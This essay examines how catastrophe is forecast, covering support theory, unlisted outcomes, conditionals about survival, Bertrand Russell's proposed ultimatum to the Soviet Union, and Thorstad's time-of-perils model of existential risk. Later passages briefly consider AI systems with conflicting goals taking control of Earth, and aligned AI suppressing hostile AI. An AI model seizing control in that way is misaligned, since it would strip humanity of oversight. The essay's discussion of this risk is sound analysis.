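The word "catastrophe" may bring less to mind than "a deliberate attack, or a war by accident, or a collapse after a smaller war". Suppose "catastrophe" and "peace" each have a support of 4. The judged probability of catastrophe is its share of the total support, 4/8, or 50 per cent. If a writer describes three routes to catastrophe, with supports of 2, 2 and 3, and leaves "peace" as a single word, the probability rises to 7/11, or about 64 per cent. If the writer also describes several ways peace might last, and their supports add up to 7, the probability returns to 50 per cent.

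Catastrophe forecasters usually do only the first half of this. They describe the disasters in detail, because disasters are their subject, and say little or nothing about the alternative. Slovic and colleagues recount what happened when leading researchers in recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, told the public about some remote and hypothetical dangers. At first people praised the researchers for acting responsibly. Then the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, people forgot in much of the discussion that the dangers were hypothetical, and the researchers soon regretted raising them.

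The experiment closest to Russell's subject concerned the Cuban missile crisis. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to judge in hindsight how likely a peaceful ending had been at successive points in the crisis. The experts separately judged how likely the more violent endings had been. Some first had to divide these endings into narrower kinds, for example by whether the fighting stayed local and whether anyone used nuclear weapons.

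This exercise reduced hindsight bias. Experts who had unpacked the violent endings found them more probable and were less inclined to see the peaceful one as inevitable. But the probabilities they gave to peace and to violence added up to more than 100 per cent, so at least some of the increase was inflation. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that open-minded experts, who draw on many different ideas, were the worst affected. Dogmatic experts dismissed the alternatives and stayed more consistent.

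Support theory can produce such totals too. Suppose three outcomes each have a support of 2 when named, but any two of them have a support of only 3 when lumped into "something else". A person who considers each outcome separately gives it 2/5, or 40 per cent, for a total of 120 per cent. The theory also implies that the judged probabilities of a claim and its denial always add up to 100 per cent, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

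The car study couldn't have detected this inflation because its instructions required every answer to add up to 100. It is sensible for forecasters to follow the same rule and to describe dull outcomes in as much detail as frightening ones. These practices don't guarantee a correct estimate or establish how much probability to leave for outcomes that nobody has described.

### How much probability should the catch-all get?

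The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a reason for not setting the probability of unlisted outcomes at zero. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he points out that scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the truth is among the theories they have thought of. Stanford examined nineteenth-century theories of heredity and found that capable scientists had repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted. He calls these *unconceived alternatives* and infers that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

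Critics reply that modern science is larger and better organised than Darwin's, so science's past failures may be a poor guide. Stanford's examples also concern the hidden workings of nature, where the range of possible theories is vast, while a forecaster can list outcomes in much broader categories. Still, Russell was in the position Stanford describes, because he arrived at world government by ruling out every other way for civilisation to survive.

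The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) asked how a person should revise her probabilities when she learns of a possibility she had never considered. Their answer, *reverse Bayesianism*, requires that the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same. Suppose a reader of Russell gives extinction 30 per cent, barbarism 30 and world government 40. Then she reads Brodie and decides to give lasting deterrence 50 per cent. By this rule she halves the others, to 15, 15 and 20. The rule does not determine what probability she should give the new possibility.

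The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, whose book *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) covers the subject, think the rule is sometimes wrong. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house after saying that she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they were planning your surprise birthday party. This new possibility makes an affair less likely compared with an innocent friendship, because what you saw no longer favours the affair so strongly. The probabilities of the old possibilities therefore don't shrink in equal proportion.

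The same seems true of Russell's reader. She expected world government mainly because she thought nothing else could stop a war. Once she believes that deterrence might, she should see less reason for governments to give up their armies, and should probably cut the 40 per cent she gave world government by more than half. If so, giving "none of the above" a large enough probability won't fully protect a forecaster from an omission, because the missing outcome may change the relative odds of the outcomes she did list.

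Ord and colleagues approach the problem from the argument behind a forecast. When a report gives the probability of a catastrophe, they observe, it really gives the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe. Then

P(X) = P(X|sound) × P(sound) + P(X|unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, and its argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total probability. The case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

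One in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the leading journals' papers do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish three kinds of flaw: the background theory may be inadequate, as Kelvin's was, the model that applies the theory may omit something, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

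Small chances of error also add up. One safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the risk that it would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year of operation. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a one in ten thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, over a million times larger than the risk the analysis was meant to bound. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, at a conference in Oxford, spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that number as a final estimate.

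The formula works in the other direction for forecasts that are nearly certain. Let X now be "one of Russell's three outcomes happens by 2000", and suppose that his argument, if sound, makes X certain. It has five steps. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has a chance of 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59 per cent. The forecast then depends on how likely the three outcomes are if the argument fails:

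| P(one of the three \| argument unsound) | P(one of the three) | Left for the catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 37% |
| 30% | 71% | 29% |
| 80% | 92% | 8% |

The main objection to the method is that nothing determines the numbers in the first column. If the argument is unsound, we have lost our reason for thinking what we did, and we may have nothing to put in its place. The probability that the argument is sound is also hard to estimate, but we can at least use retraction rates and known errors.

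Ord and colleagues concede most of this. In discussing the Large Hadron Collider, they suppose for illustration that society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths and that the safety argument has a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They admit that we have very little idea what that chance is, but they object to treating it as negligible without an argument.

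A critic can object that this standard would rule out almost anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The reply is that where there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. That is reasonable for pencils, but it makes the last term depend on a judgment about which mechanisms are plausible, and people get those judgments wrong when they overlook an outcome.

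Independent arguments are a better remedy. If a second argument reaches the same conclusion from different premises, both have to fail before the unknown term matters. The collider's report on black-hole safety gave three such arguments. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case any danger would already be evident from the ones made by cosmic rays. If that is also wrong, the survival of very dense stars limits how fast a black hole could consume the Earth. Russell had only one argument for his list, and it depended on the claim that rival armed states must eventually fight.

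A forecaster who has no second argument can at least check how often people are wrong when they feel sure. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give on their answers. Answers given at odds of 100 to 1 should have been right 99 per cent of the time, but were right 73 per cent of the time. At odds of a million to one or more, people were right 90 per cent of the time. Questions about causes of death are very different from questions about the next fifty years of world history, so forecasters should not copy these figures into a forecast. But the figures suggest that a catch-all of 1 per cent is much too small when a forecaster's only evidence that her list is complete is that it seems complete to her.

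## What does a claim of the form "if we survive, then" say?

Russell's list commits him to the sentence "if civilisation survives, there will be a world government". Someone who asserts this may mean only that survival without a world government won't happen. They may instead mean that survivors would very probably live under one, or that civilisation cannot survive without one. Different evidence counts against each claim, and only the last is a reason to set up a world government.

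### When nobody survives

The weakest reading is the *material conditional*, on which "if S, then G" means only "either S is false or G is true". Let S be "civilisation survives to 2000" and G be "there is a world government by 2000". The conditional is then false only if civilisation survives to 2000 without a world government by then. Russell's list also excludes only that case, so the list and the material conditional are the same claim.

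Extinction makes a material conditional true whatever its second half is. If a war had killed everyone in 1975, it would have been true that if civilisation survived to 2000 there would be a world government. It would have been equally true that if civilisation survived there would be none. Pessimists can therefore be confident of such sentences without knowing anything about governments:

P(material conditional) = 1 − P(S) × P(not G|S)

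Suppose a forecaster gives civilisation a 5 per cent chance of surviving, and thinks that if it does survive, the chance of a world government is 20 per cent. The material conditional "if we survive, there will be a world government" then has a probability of 1 − 0.05 × 0.8, or 96 per cent. But she expects survivors to have no world government, so she would not say "if we survive, there will be one". The material conditional therefore can't be what people ordinarily mean by such claims.

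### Called-off bets

In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that two people arguing about "if p, will q?" are adding p hypothetically to what they know, and then arguing about q. On this view, a person's confidence in "if we survive, there will be a world government" should equal P(G|S), the probability she assigns to a world government given that we survive. The philosopher Ernest Adams later built a logic of conditionals on the same idea.

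The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected conditional probability with a special kind of bet, which both sides call off if the first half of the conditional turns out false. Imagine a ticket that costs x pounds. It pays £1 if civilisation survives with a world government and nothing if civilisation survives without one. If civilisation doesn't survive, the seller refunds the price. The buyer gains 1 − x in the first case and loses x in the second, so the price is fair when

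(1 − x) × P(S and G) = x × P(S and not G)

and therefore

x = P(S and G) / P(S) = P(G|S)

The pessimistic forecaster should pay 20p for this ticket, and should still pay 20p if she becomes more optimistic about survival but keeps the same view of what survivors will have. The bet is only a device for working out what she believes, so it doesn't matter that nobody would be around to pay the refund.

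On this reading, extinction would make an "if we survive, then" claim neither true nor false, which is how de Finetti treated any conditional whose first half is false. The philosopher David Lewis proved in 1976 that, apart from trivial cases, no ordinary true-or-false sentence has a probability that matches the conditional probability for every possible set of beliefs. So it is a mistake to ask what would make the conditional true in a world where everyone has died.

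Survival without a world government counts against a high value of P(G|S), and it refutes a value of 100 per cent. Civilisation reached 2001, so Russell's bet was not called off, and anyone who had paid 90p for the ticket because of his essay would have lost the 90p. The result would have been much less surprising to someone who had paid 30p. A single result can't show which price was right in 1950, but it favours the lower one.

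### Necessary for survival

When Russell called a single armed authority indispensable in 1961, he meant something stronger than either of these readings. He meant that without world government, the probability of survival, P(S|no G), is zero or close to it.

The claim that civilisation can't survive without a world government implies that if it survives, it will have one. But the conditional doesn't imply that civilisation needs a world government to survive. For example, "If the patient survives the operation, she will have a scar" is almost certainly true, but the scar doesn't help her survive.

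If humanity survives a period without a world government, this refutes the claim that survival was impossible without one, but only for that period. Humanity survived from 1950 to 2000 without a world government, but may still need one to survive until 3000.

Most people who call something necessary for survival mean that we would *probably* not survive without it. Fifty years of survival count against that claim too, though less heavily. It also matters whether something else, such as deterrence, could do the same job, and how close the rival states came to war. A nuclear war between separate states would have shown that the old system could fail, but it would not have proved Russell right, because a world government might have failed as well, for example by splitting in a civil war over who commanded its weapons.

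### Does coordination help?

Some people look at the likeliest ways for humanity to survive, notice that most of them contain a certain thing, and conclude that it is worth working for. Let C be some form of coordination between rival powers, such as a treaty. These invented figures show how badly P(C|S) can mislead about whether C helps:

| Coordination is | P(C) | P(S\|C) | P(S\|no C) | P(C\|S) |
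|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely, very helpful | 20% | 90% | 50% | 31% |
| Likely, useless | 90% | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Likely, harmful | 95% | 50% | 90% | 91% |
| Very unlikely, strictly necessary | 1% | 10% | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the chance of surviving with a treaty is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, and the chance of surviving without one is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. So the treaty is present in 18 out of every 58 cases of survival, or 31 per cent. A forecaster who says "if we survive, it will probably be without a treaty" is correct. But a government that stopped negotiating for this reason would give up the chance of a treaty, which would raise its chance of survival from 50 to 90 per cent. In the third row, the treaty makes survival much less likely, but 91 per cent of cases of survival include it because it is present in almost all cases.

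It is better to compare P(C|S) with P(C). By Bayes' rule,

P(C|S) / P(C) = P(S|C) / P(S)

so if learning that we survive makes C more probable, then C makes survival more probable, in the sense that the two tend to go together. In the first row the probability of a treaty rises from 20 to 31 per cent. In the third it falls from 95 to 91.

Even this isn't enough for someone deciding what to do, because two things can go together without either causing the other. Suppose the world is equally likely to be calm or tense. In a calm world the powers have an 80 per cent chance of signing a treaty and a 90 per cent chance of surviving. In a tense world those chances are 20 per cent and 30 per cent. Signing doesn't change the chance of survival in either world. But P(S|C) is 78 per cent and P(S|no C) is 42 per cent, because a treaty is a sign that the world is calm.

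This matters most when someone proposes to impose coordination by force. Governments that agree to share power probably already get on fairly well, so we can learn little from their prospects about a world in which one side makes the other sign.

### Russell's ultimatum

From 1945 Russell proposed something close to this. Some invented figures show how much his case depended on the claim of necessity. Suppose the West threatens the Soviet Union with war unless it accepts international control of atomic weapons, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the Soviet Union gives way. If it does, civilisation has a 95 per cent chance of surviving. If it refuses, there is a war, which civilisation has a 70 per cent chance of surviving. The overall chance of survival is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 85 per cent.

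Whether 85 per cent is good depends on the chance of survival without the ultimatum. If world government is necessary and can't come about any other way, that chance is zero, and the ultimatum is better than nothing, as would be any other scheme with a 1 per cent chance of working. If rival armed states have a 90 per cent chance of coexisting, the ultimatum lowers the chance of survival, quite apart from the people killed if it leads to war. Calling world government "necessary" rules out this second case by assuming that the chance of survival without it is zero.

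At first, Russell accepted the claim of necessity but refused to act on it. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, quotes a letter of 1 September 1945 in which Russell wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years, followed by a world empire based on the atomic bomb, could save the world. He added that this was something "which I should not dream of advocating".

Seven weeks later, in the popular magazine *Cavalcade*, he proposed a confederation of nations that the Soviet Union would have to join. If it still refused after "mature consideration", he wrote, war would be justified, and an excuse for one "would not be difficult to find". In a speech in December 1947 he suggested the alliance might tell the Russians that "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think they would give in, but if they didn't, he thought a war fought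 soon might still leave the world with a single government.

Lackey considers the *Cavalcade* article a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war. Russell wanted the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty, and Lackey thinks that when the terms are that harsh, "attack unless they accept" is almost the same as "attack".

Perkins finds this too coarse. The Soviet Union would have lost the right to arm itself and make war, but could have remained socialist. He distinguishes between proposing to attack at once, threatening to attack if the other side doesn't give way and expecting it to refuse, and making the same threat but expecting it to give way. He finds only the last in Russell's public statements of 1945–47. In March 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, Russell still recommended the threat but offered "no opinion" on how the Russians would respond. Later that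 year his articles mostly recommended stronger Western defences. The exception, which Perkins doesn't try to excuse, is a private letter that May to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent. In it Russell endorsed the threat but wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

The two philosophers then argued about whether Russell's expectations matter morally. Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, imagines two serial killers who have each resolved to murder the next girl they meet in a pink polka-dot dress. One puts the chance of meeting such a girl at 5 per cent and the other at 10. Lackey finds them equally wicked. Perkins (1996), in *Response to Lackey on "Conditional Preventive War"*, adds a third killer who puts the chance at 95 per cent, and asks whether he isn't worse, since he fully expects to kill someone.

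Perkins's example is good, but Lackey has a better argument than the polka dots. The harm depends on the *actual* probability that the other side refuses, and a person who makes threats has a duty to find out what it is. Russell had very little information about how the Soviet government would react. The threat would also have worked only if Stalin believed it, so the West would have had either to make an ineffective bluff or to commit itself to killing a great many people. Russell accepted the need for that commitment, saying in a 1959 television interview that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

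Perkins replies that Russell's optimism was reasonable, since the Soviet Union was devastated, was demobilising and had no atomic bomb. This reply helps us judge how much to blame Russell, but it is less useful to a government deciding whether to send the ultimatum. Some informed people at the time expected threats to backfire. The American diplomat George Kennan warned in 1947 that threats could put the Soviet government in a position where it could not risk giving way, even if doing so made sense. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, defends Russell on most points but finds no sign that Russell had considered Kennan's argument.

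Even when a goal is necessary, people still have to choose how to pursue it. Einstein also wanted a world authority, but he proposed inviting the Russians and, if they declined, starting without them and keeping the invitation open. Blitz doubts that this would have worked, because in the twentieth century states accepted international organisations only after major wars. He may be right, but a plan that will probably fail without doing much harm can still be better than one whose failure could mean nuclear war.

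As a last defence, Perkins appeals to necessity. Russell believed that international control of atomic weapons was necessary and sufficient for long-term survival. If he was right, Perkins argues, the ultimatum was like running a slight risk of committing a murder to prevent a near-certain massacre, and the risk may yet prove to have been worth taking. This is the strongest argument for Russell, and it depends on the massacre being near-certain.

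Russell was not always sure that peace required a world government. Perkins points out that the *Cavalcade* article ends with a second, more modest proposal, in which the United States would keep its monopoly of the bomb and protect any country that allied with it and made no bombs of its own. Russell called this less desirable and less effective, but thought it could in all likelihood keep the peace at a cost "immeasurably less than that of another war". The proposal resembles NATO, which twelve countries founded four years later.

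Russell also described coexistence explicitly in an April 1948 *Horizon* article that Blitz analyses in detail. One of the six possible outcomes he listed was that the two sides would divide the world between them, as Christendom and Islam had in the Middle Ages, with only occasional small wars at the edges. He thought this unlikely, but preferred it to every other outcome he considered at all probable. So two years before the three-part forecast in *Unpopular Essays*, he had published a list that included something very like the outcome missing from that forecast.

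In November 1948, after a talk at Westminster School in London, Russell answered a question by giving three alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": war before the Russians had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission as unthinkable, and he thought the choice between the two wars was clear. Nigel Lawson, later Chancellor of the Exchequer, heard the talk as a pupil. More than fifty years later, he wrote to *The Economist* that Russell had advocated a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

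Nicholas Griffin, an editor of Russell's letters, objected that Lawson had dropped the "if". Lawson answered that Russell had *expected* the Russian policy to continue. Griffin was right about the grammar, but Lawson's answer is serious. Anyone who asserts "if A, then B" and also believes A is committed to B, so a speaker can disclaim B only to the extent that he doubts A.

Blitz defends Russell by pointing to the body of the talk, where Russell recommended strengthening the West and hoped the Russians would see that they could not win a war. Blitz compares Russell to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a confession, and argues that Russell advocated a threat of war but never a preventive war. In his reply, *Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins largely agrees but complains that this makes the policy sound too mild, because the West would have had to start the war if the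 Russians had refused.

### Planning for the case in which we survive

A person who saves for a pension plans for the case in which she lives long enough to draw it. This is sensible even if she thinks she will probably die first, because the savings are useful to her only if she lives that long. Similarly, someone deciding what seeds to store for the survivors of a nuclear war should assume that there will be survivors.

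Bridge players use a similar rule. If a player can make her contract only when the opponent on her left holds the king, she should play as though he does, because she loses whatever she plays if he doesn't.

The rule is sound because cases in which two plans lead to the same result cancel out when we compare the plans, however likely those cases are. They include some cases in which we survive. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that humanity survives whatever anyone does, a 50 per cent chance that it dies whatever anyone does, and a 10 per cent chance that the outcome depends on us. If we succeed in half of that last 10 per cent, the total chance of survival is 45 per cent, and eight ninths of it comes from worlds in which our efforts made no difference. A planner who simply assumes survival will therefore think mostly about those worlds, when she should think about the 10 per cent in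 which the outcome depends on us.

The bridge player also has to check how badly her play could fail if the king is somewhere else, because in some forms of the game losing by three tricks is much worse than losing by one. Plans for avoiding extinction can also do harm if their assumptions are false. They may ruin people's last years, start a war that would not otherwise have happened, or use up money and attention that a better plan needed.

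Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attacked a careless version of this reasoning in "Death with Dignity", a post published on 1 April 2022. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke, though the pessimism was real. Yudkowsky opens by claiming that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". *Alignment* here means steering the goals of very capable AI systems well enough that they don't kill everyone.

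In the post, Yudkowsky imagines a reader with a clever scheme that almost certainly won't work. The reader argues that if the scheme can't work, everyone is dead anyway, so he should act as if it will. Yudkowsky disagrees. He thinks people in the surviving worlds survive because they kept an accurate picture of their situation, and so were ready to use good luck that nobody had predicted. Something somewhere going unexpectedly well is much more likely than one person's favourite assumption turning out to be true.

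His other objection is that people don't stop at one assumption. Each time they meet another unwelcome fact, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. He allows that an expected-value argument might justify risking everything on one improbable assumption, but only one, and people who argue this way usually don't keep track of how many they have made.

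The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a plan needs five independent assumptions, each with a 30 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all five hold is 0.3⁵, or about a quarter of one per cent. So even if the plan is certain to succeed when they hold, it adds at most about a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of survival. A dull plan that needs no special assumptions and raises the chance from 10 to 11 per cent adds about four times as much. But someone used to imagining the world in which all five assumptions are true will think the first plan always works and the dull one hardly helps.

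This is an argument against losing track of the probabilities, which the bridge player doesn't do. She can assume for one decision that the king is on her left and still know that it probably isn't. Different groups can also sensibly rely on different assumptions. Some researchers hope that AI systems will help to solve alignment before they become dangerous, which Kraus considers perhaps the most important reason for optimism. That possibility can deserve some people's work even if nobody is confident of it. If ten groups each rely on a different, independent assumption with a 10 per cent chance of being true, the chance that at least one group is right is 65 per cent, compared with one in ten billion for a single group that needs all ten assumptions to be true.

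Russell's ultimatum also relied on convenient assumptions. If the Soviet government refused to give way, the war had to be short, the West had to win it, and the winners had to turn victory into a lasting world government. At the school conference in 1948, someone in the audience asked how he knew the war would be short. According to the stenographer's note, which Lackey quotes, Russell replied that "some people who knew" had told him.

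## Does surviving a dangerous period make later survival more likely?

In 1961 Russell thought luck might carry humanity through periods of great danger, but that it would not last. Many people who worry about catastrophe today are more hopeful about the long run. They think the risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through the next century or the next few. This is the *time of perils* hypothesis. It concerns *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved.

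The name "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), which imagines civilisations on many planets acquiring the power to destroy themselves. Some limit what their members may do and "safely pass through" this period, while the rest perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries, and that its descendants could then spread through the galaxy. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He hopes that humanity will become wise enough to lower the risk permanently.

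### Thorstad's model

The philosopher David Thorstad worked out how much depends on that fall in risk. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, started from a model of Ord's in which every century of human life is worth v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and no other catastrophe counts. The future is then worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

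At a risk of 20 per cent a century, that is 4 centuries' worth of value. At 0.1 per cent it is 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for what follows, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = fv

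and r has disappeared. With v = 1 and f = 10 per cent, the gain is 0.1, a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 1 per cent. At the higher risk the effort is more likely to save us, but it saves a shorter future.

If the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level s, the gain becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is never more than fv. The second is the chance that the effort saves us this century, times the chance of getting through the remaining dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future after them. With v = 1, f = 10 per cent and a present risk of 20 per cent, the formula gives these gains:

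| Dangerous centuries | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(In the main text of both this paper and a later draft, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad attaches the figure of 160 to a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but his tables agree with this one.)

The danger this century and the effort against it are the same in every cell. The gain can be 0.1 or 200 depending only on what happens if we survive, so anyone who thinks that reducing today's risk has enormous value is relying on a claim about what follows survival. That claim has to be that the risk will fall soon. If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century for twenty centuries, the chance of ever reaching safety is only about 1 per cent, and the gain falls to 3.

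Thorstad looked for a large gain without assuming that risk falls over time. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, the gain is still only 0.5 at a constant risk of 20 per cent. If value grows with the square of the century's number, the gain is 4.5. If every century has the same value, even an effort that cut the risk by a tenth in all future centuries would add only five ninths of a century's value.

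The assumption affects estimates of what it costs to save lives. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of each year of life saved by spending $250 billion on biosecurity. One of their calculations gave $18 to $50, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise go on living for a million years. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) added a constant risk of 20 per cent a century from all causes, which raised the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000.

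Few pessimists believe in a constant 20 per cent risk per century. When Thorstad posted *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader commented that estimates like Ord's are for this century only. Thorstad replied that one could read his paper as showing that pessimists should probably accept the time of perils. The dispute is about whether they have good reasons to accept it.

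### Settling other planets

Thorstad's general worry is that the pessimists' own reasoning suggests the risk will rise. They think it is high because technology has given people new means of destruction, and future technology will probably be far more powerful. Anyone who expects the risk to fall needs to explain what will lower it.

Sagan's answer was to settle space, because a civilisation on many planets can survive losing one. If ten settlements each had an independent 20 per cent chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million. But the total risk can't be lower than the risk from a single danger that reaches every settlement. If that danger has a 1 per cent chance per century, the table's first column applies however many planets people settle.

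So the argument depends on which dangers would spread beyond Earth. Asteroids and supervolcanoes wouldn't, but Ord puts all natural risks at one in ten thousand for the next century. Removing them would cut his total risk estimate of one in six by less than a tenth of 1 per cent. Most of the rest comes from engineered diseases and AI systems with goals that conflict with ours. Thorstad doubts that a machine that had taken control of the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". He also thinks that people able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to Mars.

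A commenter thought Thorstad had been too quick about Mars. The commenter argued that everyone on Earth dying would give ample warning, and that disease would not spread easily in a settlement full of airlocks. Also, if each self-sustaining colony founded another every century, there would be far more than one within Thorstad's twenty centuries. Thorstad agreed that COVID might well not have reached Mars, but he thought this pace of settlement too fast, because doubling every century gives over a million settlements after twenty centuries and the nearest star is more than four light years away. Rendall (2024) criticises Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils* but shares his starting point that without "a real game-changer, in the long run we're stuffed".

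A Martian colony would be useful protection against a plague, but much less so against AI. Settlements separated by great distances might help against AI, but they would probably take too many centuries to establish for the dangerous period to be short.

### Wiser or richer

Sagan also thought we had become powerful without becoming correspondingly wise. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single agent that could acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individual people change little.

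Thorstad estimates how much more reason governments would have to prevent extinction if the world were united. India and China each contain over 15 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would answer for less than seven times as many people as either country's government does. Thorstad generously puts the increase at no more than a factor of twenty, but a fall in risk from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent is a factor of 2,000. On patience, he notes that some countries have appointed commissioners or assemblies to speak for future generations, but he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

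This leaves out Russell's hope that a world government would end wars between states, not just give leaders more reason to prevent them. Removing a cause can reduce a risk by much more than a factor of twenty. But the objection to Ord still holds, since he doesn't explain why humanity would become so virtuous within a few centuries.

The economist's version of the argument doesn't need virtue. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) divided an economy into one sector that makes things to consume and another that makes people safer. In his model

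risk = constant × C^ε / H^β

where C is the output of consumption goods, H is the output of safety, and ε and β determine how strongly each affects the risk. As people get richer, another unit of consumption adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose by dying. They should therefore move workers and researchers into safety. Suppose ε and β are both 1, and the share of workers in safety rises from 1 to 10 per cent. Safety output grows tenfold, consumption falls from 99 to 90, and the risk drops to about an eleventh of what it was. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero.

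Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has three objections. First, pessimists mostly fear new technology, not consumption, and technology helps to produce both outputs in the model. Second, safety research can be dangerous, because a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. Third, Aschenbrenner's result describes what societies would do if they allocated resources optimally, but each country would prefer others to pay for the world's safety, and most of the people who would benefit aren't born yet.

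### Protective technology and AI

Another commenter on Thorstad's post expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. In the commenter's view, cheap detection and sterilisation would stop epidemics, local manufacturing would help societies recover from disruption, and AI with the right goals would block AI with the wrong ones. The commenter adds that automated police might enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also suggests that safe and powerful AI could automate many measures against other catastrophes.

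But research also produces the weapons. In the economic model of *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the time of perils begins when many people become able to engineer biological weapons, which is 15 years away in the main calculation. If it begins next year instead, the estimated return on science is about 5 per cent lower. If the model is right, humanity hasn't yet entered the dangerous period, so its survival so far tells us little about how it will cope.

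AI is the most important reason to expect risk to fall, and Thorstad's paper doesn't assess it. He mentions the idea that AI might put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk, which is close to Russell's world government, but says the questions are too difficult to address in one paper. Commenters who disagree with him about much else consider AI the strongest argument for a fall in risk. His conclusion that the hypothesis lacks support therefore covers only the reasons he examined.

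The AI argument also has a weak point. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* asks why a well-behaved AI should be able to fend off hostile ones 99.9 per cent of the time, and suggests that hostile AI alone poses a continuing extinction risk of perhaps 1 to 5 per cent a century. If there is one dangerous century with a 20 per cent risk, that would reduce the gain in Thorstad's model from 200 to between 0.4 and 2.

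In a discussion of *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers 2025), a participant wondered how people who expect alignment to fail can count on aligned AI to end the time of perils. The two views are consistent, because someone can give alignment a 20 per cent chance of working and still think that the future would be safe if it did. But how far the risk falls if humanity survives depends on how it survives. It could survive because governments banned the technology, and then it would have no AI guardian and would have to keep enforcing the ban.

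### Is a small chance of safety enough?

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high on average, so the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. In the model, a 1 per cent chance of the gain of 200 gives an expected gain of 2, twenty times the gain of 0.1 at constant risk. Even with a probability of one in 2,000, the hypothesis would add as much as the constant-risk case.

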